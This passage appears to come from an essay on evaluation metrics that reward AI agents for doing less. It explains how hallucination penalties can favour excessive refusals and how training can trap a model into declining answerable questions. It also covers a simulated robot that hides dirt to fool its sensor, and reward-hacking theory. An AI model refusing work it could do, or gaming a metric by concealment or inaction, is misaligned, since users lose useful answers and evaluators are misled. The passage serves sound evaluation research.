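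The refusals also affected a more prominent score. Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks in its Intelligence Index, on which MiniCPM5-1B scored 17.9, against 12.7 for its predecessor. According to VentureBeat, the version of the index then in use gave accuracy and hallucination rate on this benchmark a weight of 6.25% each. A hallucination rate of 1% earns about 6.2 points. The predecessor's score of −85 implies a rate of at least 85%, which earns at most 0.9. The difference is about as large as the whole gap between the two models. (The 1% figure dates from after a change of grading model, so the match is approximate.)

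Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination 5%. A model that declines every question still gets 5 of these 15 points, and a model that answers every question needs 50% accuracy to match it. With results like Fable 5.1's, a model loses almost nothing by withholding correct answers. If its accuracy fell from 68% to 67% because it declined questions it could have answered correctly, it would lose 0.10 points for accuracy and gain about 0.10 for a lower hallucination rate.

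Nothing suggests that OpenBMB tuned MiniCPM5-1B to this benchmark. Artificial Analysis praised the model's refusals as more honest than guessing, which is fair because competing models gave users mostly false answers.

### Accuracy alone rewards guessing

Reporting only overall accuracy avoids all these problems but encourages a model to answer even when it is likely to be wrong, because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. In the worked example, the model gets its highest accuracy, 55%, by answering all 100 questions, although the last 50 answers add only 13 correct ones and 37 wrong ones.

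Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because of how evaluations score their answers. They show that training would lead to some errors even if every text in the training data were true, and argue that evaluations then give developers little reason to remove them. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. In one example, three popular models each gave a title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong. Under plain accuracy, they scored the same as a model that admitted it didn't know.

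### A stated confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose instructions that state a confidence target t, such as 75%, which the model should meet before it answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

To see why this works, let q be the probability that the model's answer is right. If it answers, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

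Answering is worthwhile if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. The model should therefore answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the target. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1 (as on AA-Omniscience), 75% gives 3, and 90% gives 9, which Wei and colleagues used as an example.

The next table scores the hypothetical model from the worked example under four targets.

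| Target | Penalty per wrong answer | Answers 10 | Answers 50 | Answers all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 42 | 55 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 10 | 39.3 | 40 |
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 34 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | −30 | −350 |

The best strategy is to answer every question at the two lower confidence targets, 50 questions at the 50% target, and only ten at the 90% target. The instructions therefore need to specify the target. AA-Omniscience's instructions call for confidence but don't specify a level. A model that applied a 90% threshold would answer ten questions and score 10, when it could have scored 34.

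A user can apply the same arithmetic to choose between real models. On the AA-Omniscience v1.1 figures, Fable 5.1 gives about nine more correct answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about 0.54 times as much harm as a correct one does good, which corresponds to a target of about 35%. At higher targets, Carbon is better. Both models might behave differently if their instructions stated a target.

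Even with a confidence target, a model that refuses every question scores 0 and so outranks every model with a negative score. The target also helps only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence and found that they consistently overstated it. If a model reports 80% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, it will answer when the target is 75% and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. When Wei and colleagues instead asked each question 100 times, the frequency of o1-preview's most common answer roughly matched how often that answer was right. Repeated sampling may therefore be a better guide than stated confidence to whether a model should answer.

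### When declining is the right action

Declining to answer is often more useful than answering, because a wrong drug dose can harm a patient, while a reader who is told "I don't know" can check a reference book. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit systems with search tools, because the system can look up whatever the model declines to answer.

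Whether a refusal is reasonable depends on the answer the model would otherwise have given and on how reliable users need its answers to be. In the worked example, the model that stops after ten questions declines 40 others that it would get right 80% of the time. It should decline them if users need 90% reliability, but if 50% is enough, declining them lowers its score by 24 points. The refusals are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from their number, or from high accuracy among attempted questions, whether the model is being careful or unhelpful.

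Too much caution counts as gaming only if training, or a designer choosing between versions of a model, favoured refusals because they raised a score.

### How training can produce too many refusals

Training against wrong answers can push a model towards declining to answer, and the effect depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Suppose a model gives eight responses to a question under the group comparison described earlier. Two are right, four are wrong and two decline to answer. The table shows how far the reward for each kind of response is above or below the group's average.

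| Penalty per wrong answer | Average reward | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 9 | −4.25 | +5.25 | +4.25 | −4.75 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training discourages refusals as much as wrong answers, so the model learns to guess. With a penalty of 1, training encourages refusals one-fifth as strongly as correct answers. With a penalty of 9, it encourages refusals about four-fifths as strongly as correct answers, and refusals are much easier to produce.

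Refusing is reasonable at this stage, because the model is right only a third of the time when it answers. But once all eight attempts decline, they all earn 0 and the model is stuck in the inaction trap that Li and Shi describe, even if it could have learned the answer by then. Refusals learned on hard questions can also spread to easier ones, just as skipped searches can spread between questions in tool-using agents.

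## How evaluators can detect and prevent it

Evaluators can use a few low-effort checks to tell whether an agent has improved or is only doing less. They can run the most useful one before training begins.

### Testing a metric with idle and lazy agents

Evaluators can check whether an efficiency ratio rewards inaction by scoring a policy that does nothing, which often takes only a line of arithmetic. If the score is high or undefined, the metric needs to be fixed. A score above zero can be harmless, for example when a crop grows without fertiliser, but evaluators should then report how much each agent improves on that score.

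Some metrics give a zero score to an agent that does nothing but reward one that does very little. Evaluators should therefore also build an agent that does very little, such as a car that parks after a kilometre or a model that answers only the question it has the highest confidence in. It helps to write down beforehand which agents ought to beat it, because people can explain away almost any ranking once they have seen it.

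Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, used a lazy agent to test a primary metric, the success rate on WebVoyager, a popular benchmark for agents that operate websites. Developers were reporting rates near 90%. The lazy agent only typed a Google query, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, but it solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, the harder benchmark the researchers designed as a replacement, it solved 22 of 100, including about half of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones.

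### Reporting the parts of a ratio

Two agents can have the same efficiency ratio even when one does ten times as much work as the other. On 100 questions, an agent that gets 60 correct answers from 200 tool calls and an agent that gets 6 from 20 both average 30 correct answers per 100 calls. Evaluators can tell them apart by publishing the numerator and denominator separately.

Evaluators should also report how much the agent did, including the share of episodes in which it did nothing. An average of one tool call per question could mean one call on every question, or ten calls on a tenth of the questions and none on the rest.

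A plain count of actions can also mislead, because a stuck agent may keep acting without effect. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 118 simple video games. It counted a step as meaningful only if it changed the reward or something in the game world, and it excluded moves that cancelled out within four steps. The longest run of steps without any effect averaged 137 in games the model lost and 14 in games it won. A plain count would have included these steps as activity, although the model was often walking into a wall.

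### Splitting activity by outcome

Evaluators can interpret an agent's activity more easily when they separate successes from failures, and tasks where acting helps from tasks where it doesn't. *ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent can click and type like a person, or call a tool that does several of those steps at once. The table shows average tool calls per task on 333 tasks, of which 238 are easier with tools.

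| Agent | Tools help, success | Tools help, failure | Tools unnecessary, success | Tools unnecessary, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolCUA | 2.11 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Same model before training | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.30 | 5.40 | 2.90 | 3.80 |

The split shows that ToolCUA uses tools when it succeeds on tasks where they help, and almost never where they are unnecessary. Its overall average of only 0.74 calls per task could, on its own, suggest an agent that has mostly stopped using tools.

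ToolCUA failed about 129 of the 238 tasks where tools help, and it hardly ever called a tool on the tasks it failed. Hu and colleagues take the overall pattern as evidence that the agent uses tools selectively, but an agent that underuses its tools would also fail without trying them. Evaluators could test which explanation is right by rerunning the failed tasks and requiring at least one tool call.

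To split tasks this way, evaluators need to know which ones benefit from action. Hu and colleagues had a strong model attempt each of their training tasks repeatedly with and without tools, then compared the success rates. Human reviewers agreed with the resulting labels on 92% of 60 tasks labelled easier with tools and 80% of 40 tasks labelled easier without.

### Watching training and varying the weight

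Evaluators can plot the main score, the secondary score and the amount of activity over training to see when an agent stopped acting, or whether it ever started, which a final score doesn't show. Hu and colleagues made these plots for a version of their agent that had skipped the preparatory training on examples of tool use. Its accuracy rose while its tool calls stayed near zero for most of the run, so a plot of accuracy alone would have hidden the problem.

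A drop in the agent's activity is a warning sign mainly when the main score also falls or stalls. If the main score holds up, the agent may only be cutting unnecessary actions.

Evaluators who can retrain the agent should also try several weights on the secondary metric. In the earlier example, inputs of 0 to 4 units produce outputs of 20, 50, 70, 80 and 84. An ideal agent uses 4 units when there is no penalty on input, then drops to 3, 2, 1 and 0 as the penalty per unit passes 4, 10, 20 and 30. If a trained agent jumps from 3 units to none at a penalty of 12, training has probably got stuck.

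To confirm this, the evaluator can take the agent trained at the lower price and score it at the higher one. At a price of 12, using 3 units scores 80 − 36 = 44, while doing nothing scores 20, so the idle agent has missed a better policy. If the agent trained at the lower price scores below the idle agent, the test is inconclusive, because another policy may still beat doing nothing. At a price of 25, for example, using 3 units scores 5 and doing nothing scores 20, but using 1 unit would score 25.

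### Auditing published metrics

The same arithmetic applies to metrics already in use. The scores below for idle and lazy agents are calculated from the published definitions. None of the papers reports an agent that exploited its metric in these ways.

In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask language models to work out a hidden rule by sending inputs to a program and observing its outputs. They define an exploration efficiency ratio as the theoretical minimum number of queries divided by the number the model used. A model that gets any of the final questions wrong scores 0. This prevents idle agents that fail from earning a high score, although the ratio is undefined for a model that makes no queries.

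The ratio has no upper limit, so it can reward guessing. Suppose the theoretical minimum for the worst case is three queries. A model that always succeeds with three queries scores 1. A model that makes one query and then guesses correctly a third of the time scores 3 on each success, so it also averages 1. A model that always succeeds but needs six queries scores only 0.5. Capping the ratio at 1 would cut the guessing model's average to 0.33. This problem doesn't affect the benchmark's main results, because Yin and colleagues give every model a fixed number of queries and rank models by accuracy.

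Xue and colleagues measure a web agent's efficiency by dividing its number of steps by the number a human needed, then averaging over the tasks the agent completed. A lower score is better. An idle agent has no score because it completes nothing, but an agent that solves only easy tasks can score very well. Suppose one agent solves 60 easy tasks in as many steps as a human and gives up on everything else. It scores 1.0. A second agent does the same on those 60 tasks and also solves 40 hard ones, taking three times as many steps as a human. The 40 extra tasks raise its score to 1.8, so it looks less efficient than the first agent.

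In the published results, OpenAI's Operator had the highest success rate, 61.3%, but took 2.6 times as many steps as a human, while the other agents took about as many as a human. Operator's success on harder tasks probably explains little of this difference, since Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded almost as often, at 56.3%. Xue and colleagues also report the number of steps on failed tasks, which for three of the agents was nearly twice the number on successful ones. Comparing two agents only on tasks that both completed would remove the advantage of skipping hard tasks.

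The overall score in *GVGAI-LLM* averages four measures, each scaled from 0 to 1: the share of meaningful steps, the number of steps (fewer is better), the reward and the win rate. Winning therefore contributes at most a quarter of the score. An idle agent scores zero for meaningful steps but gets nearly full marks for using few steps if an enemy kills it quickly. It can also score on the reward measure if other agents lost points by acting.

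The published results include a similar case. In the game Waterpuzzle, GPT-4o-mini took no meaningful steps and never won, yet it scored 0.222, not far below its average of 0.276 over all games. It scored 0.450 on Brainman, which it never won, and 0.349 on Surround, which it always won. Li and colleagues scale rewards separately for each game, so the higher score on Brainman doesn't mean the model played that game better, but the overall average combines the scores as if they were comparable.

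Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can do well on some measures while losing, and report win rates separately. They defend equal weights by pointing out that the measures are only weakly correlated. Weak correlation shows that the measures capture different things, but not that each one deserves credit in a lost game.

*ResonAct* (Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues, 2026) monitors teams of language-model agents while they work. One of its metrics, the waste ratio, is the share of calls that are either repeated calls to the same agent or failed tool calls. The ratio is set to zero when the team makes no calls, so an idle team gets a perfect score. A team that finishes a job in 20 calls, with three repeats and one failure, gets 0.2.

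Chintada and colleagues call the waste ratio a heuristic and warn that some repeated calls are legitimate. They also track how many tasks the team completes and give any unfinished run zero on a separate measure of economy, so an idle team would score poorly on both. A leaderboard that used only the waste ratio would lack that protection.

*Arbor* (Prakriya, Hou and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents that repeatedly edit software to make it faster. An agent that stops after one success can do well on several of its metrics, including the improvement per attempt and the share of attempts that produced a change worth keeping. Suppose one agent gains 5% on its first attempt and stops, while another gains 30% over 20 attempts and keeps half of its changes. The first agent averages 5 percentage points per attempt with a keep rate of 100%, while the second averages 1.5 points with a keep rate of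 50%.

Prakriya and colleagues also measure how many of the possible areas of improvement an agent explored, and the agent that stopped would score badly on this measure. In one of their sessions, stopping early would have missed the largest single gain, 17.3%, which came from the last of four kinds of change, after the earlier ones had altered where the software spent its time.

### Comparing scoring rules

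An evaluator who finds a problem can repair it in several ways. The table shows five of them applied to the earlier example, with the best score in each row in bold.

| Rule | 0 units | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per unit, if output is at least 60 | – | – | **35** | 26.7 | 21 |
| Output minus 8 per unit | 20 | 42 | 54 | **56** | 52 |
| Output, with at most 3 units allowed | 20 | 50 | 70 | **80** | – |
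| Output, reduced in proportion when input exceeds a budget of 3 | 20 | 50 | 70 | **80** | 63 |
| Hypervolume (explained below) | 0 | 120 | **150** | 120 | 64 |

Unlike the plain ratio, these rules don't rank the idle agent or the 1-unit agent first. But each rule's result depends on a number that someone has to choose.

### Gates and minimum outputs

A gate stops an agent that never succeeds from scoring well, but it doesn't stop an agent from giving up some successes to save effort on the rest, as the OTC-PO reward for tool-using agents showed. The size of the efficiency bonus limits how far this can go. Suppose a failure scores 0 and a success scores between 1 − b and 1, depending on efficiency. An agent that succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts then scores between (1 − b)p and p on average. A lazier agent can beat it only if its own success rate is above (1 − b)p.

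When b is 0.1, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can't score lower than one that succeeds 81% of the time or less. In OTC-PO with a limit of four calls, b is 0.5. An agent that makes no calls and is right 51% of the time scores 0.51, while one that makes four calls and is always right scores 0.50.

Gated rewards can still cause problems in training when all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail. Hu and colleagues gate their rewards for short paths and appropriate tool use, and discard such groups. After 20 training steps, their agent was about seven percentage points more accurate than one trained without the two efficiency rewards, so a gated efficiency reward doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

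When output is a quantity such as yield, evaluators can replace a yes-or-no gate with a minimum, like the nitrogen panel's minimum harvest. Agents then tend to aim for the minimum. If output rises evenly between 1 and 2 units of input, an agent can reach a minimum of 60 with 1.5 units, for a ratio of 40. Agents that produce more will have a lower ratio, so agents will cluster just above the minimum.

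Evaluators can look for bunching by plotting the distribution of outputs near the minimum. Phasing in credit for the ratio helps only partly. If credit rises from zero at an output of 40 to its full value at 80, the best choice moves to 3 units, where full credit begins.

### Fixed prices and caps

A fixed price per unit of input gives the right incentive if it matches what the input is worth. A confidence target applies the same idea to wrong answers. Even when the price is correct, an agent that is still learning can settle on too little input. In the earlier example with set-up costs, the first two units produce nothing and the next four add 30, 20, 10 and 4. At a price of 8, inputs of 1 to 6 units score −8, −16, 6, 18, 20 and 16. The best choice is 5 units, but an agent that has tried only 1 or 2 has seen only losses.

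A cap lets the agent use input freely up to a limit and scores it only on output. This is the safest rule against inaction because it never rewards doing less, but it gives the agent no reason to save input below the limit. An agent with a cap of 3 units will use the third even if that unit adds almost nothing to the output.

It also matters whether the cap applies to each task or to the average across tasks. On the task that requires set-up input, an agent that uses 2 units every time produces nothing. If the cap is an average of 2, the agent can use 4 units on half of the tasks and none on the rest, for an average output of 25. This may be a sensible use of scarce input, but evaluators who set an average cap should report how many tasks the agent never started.

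### A robot that hid the dirt

Designers can also penalise or cap specific kinds of cheating. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested a penalty on a simulated cleaning robot. The robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four with dirt and one with a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin, one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that look clean, while the true score counts the pieces of dirt that reach the bin.

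This exploit involves concealment rather than inaction, since the robot has to act to hide the dirt. An idle robot keeps the starting count of 20 out of a possible 24.

| Robot | Sensor count | Pieces delivered | Pieces covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle (calculated) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on the sensor count | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Trained with a penalty for hiding dirt | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The penalty was 2 points for each piece of dirt the robot covered and for any piece it still held at the end. It stopped the robot from covering dirt and restored half of the possible cleaning, with no change in the sensor count.

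The penalty probably wasn't enough by itself. The penalised robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of training data came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the robot's true score fell back towards the unpenalised robot's. The results also come from a single layout.

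Osei proves that, in this world, the rise in the sensor count always equals the number of pieces delivered plus the number of penalised events. If a rule allowed at most K penalised events, the robot would have to deliver at least as many pieces as the rise in the sensor count minus K. Osei did not train a robot under such a rule. An idle robot would satisfy the rule, because its sensor count doesn't rise, so the guarantee is useful only if the training reward also gives the robot a reason to act.

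The published figures contain two small errors, neither of which changes the main result. The penalised robot's total includes one penalty, although the paper says it abandoned no pieces. The penalty must be for a piece it was still carrying. The unpenalised robot's sensor count rose by 3 according to its final score but by 2 according to the accounting.

### Reference budgets

A reference budget works best in an evaluation if using less than the budget earns nothing extra. The fourth rule in the table multiplies output by 1 up to 3 units of input, and by 3 divided by the input beyond that. The agent with 1 unit gets no reward for its thrift, and the one with 4 loses a quarter of its score. (The budget in CARE-PO, the training method for tool-using agents, works differently, because the reward can keep rising below the budget.)

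The rule depends on a good estimate of the budget. With a budget of 4, the agent that uses 4 units wins. With a budget of 1, agents that use 1 to 4 units score 50, 35, 26.7 and 21, the same as under the original ratio. Evaluators who are unsure should err toward a high budget, since this allows some waste but doesn't reward inaction. They should also set the budget themselves, because a developer whose agent does little would gain from a low budget.

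### Reporting the whole trade-off

Evaluators can avoid a combined score by publishing the *Pareto front*, the set of agents that no other agent beats. One agent beats another if it is at least as good on both metrics and better on one. Hu and colleagues report accuracy and average steps for 15 agents. The front contains only ToolCUA, with 46.85% accuracy in 14.93 steps, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with 48.35% in 19.07. Each of the other 13 is less accurate and takes more steps than at least one of these two.

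An agent that gave up immediately would be on the Pareto front too, because no other agent would take fewer steps. Its low accuracy would be obvious on a plot but not in a list of the agents on the front.

*Hypervolume* summarizes a front as a single number. The evaluator picks a reference point, a poor result on both metrics, and measures the area between it and the agents' results. For a single agent, this area is a rectangle. The table uses a reference output of 20, which is what doing nothing produces, and a reference input of 5. The agent that uses 2 units of input produces 50 more output than the reference and uses 3 fewer units of input, so its area is 50 × 3 = 150.

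The choice of reference point implicitly weights the two scores. If the reference output in the example is 0 instead of 20, the idle agent's area is 20 × 5, or 100, which beats the 84 of the agent with the highest output. The choice also changes the ranking of real agents. With a reference point of 0% accuracy and 50 steps, ToolCUA has a larger area than Claude 4.5 Sonnet (1,643 against 1,495). If the reference accuracy is 40% instead, Claude has the larger area (258 against 240).

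Hypervolume is most useful for comparing training methods that each produce a range of agents, from frugal to thorough. It is a poor way to rank agents within one group. In the example, the agents with 1, 2, 3 and 4 units cover a joint area of 204, and removing only one agent reduces that area by 30, 20, 10 or 4, respectively. These reductions equal the marginal returns, so ranking agents by their contribution would put the laziest first.

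### Why no rule that rewards economy is completely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that this kind of problem is almost unavoidable. They call a proxy reward *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Their main theorem shows that when rewards add up over an agent's steps and the agent can freely make small changes to its behaviour, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

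An agent's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. The reward function sets the weights, which form a vector pointing in a direction in which the total rises. If the vectors for the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, some small change in behaviour will raise one total and lower the other.

For example, suppose only output matters, and the proxy is output minus 8 per unit of input. An agent that uses one less unit of input and loses 5 units of output raises the proxy by 3. A smaller penalty doesn't remove the problem, because any penalty above zero still rewards saving input when the loss of output is small enough. If a unit of input really is worth 8 units of output, the proxy is the true reward and can't be hacked in this sense.

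The theorem doesn't directly cover efficiency ratios, because they aren't sums over steps, but the same thing happens with them. Cutting input by 10% and output by 5% raises the ratio by almost 6%.

Evaluators can prevent the problem by ranking agents by the main score and using economy only to break exact ties, since an agent can then never gain a place by doing worse on the main task. But exact ties are rare, so economy would hardly ever count. If evaluators instead treat scores within two points as ties, the ranking can be circular. Suppose three agents score 90, 88.5 and 87, each more economical than the last. The second beats the first and the third beats the second on economy, but the first beats the third on the main score.

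The theorem guarantees that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues also show that for a fixed, finite list of policies, a proxy can differ from the true reward without ever ranking two policies in the opposite order. A leaderboard is such a list, so a metric may rank the first ten agents correctly and misrank the eleventh, especially if that agent's designers trained it on the metric. Evaluators therefore need to repeat their checks as new agents arrive.
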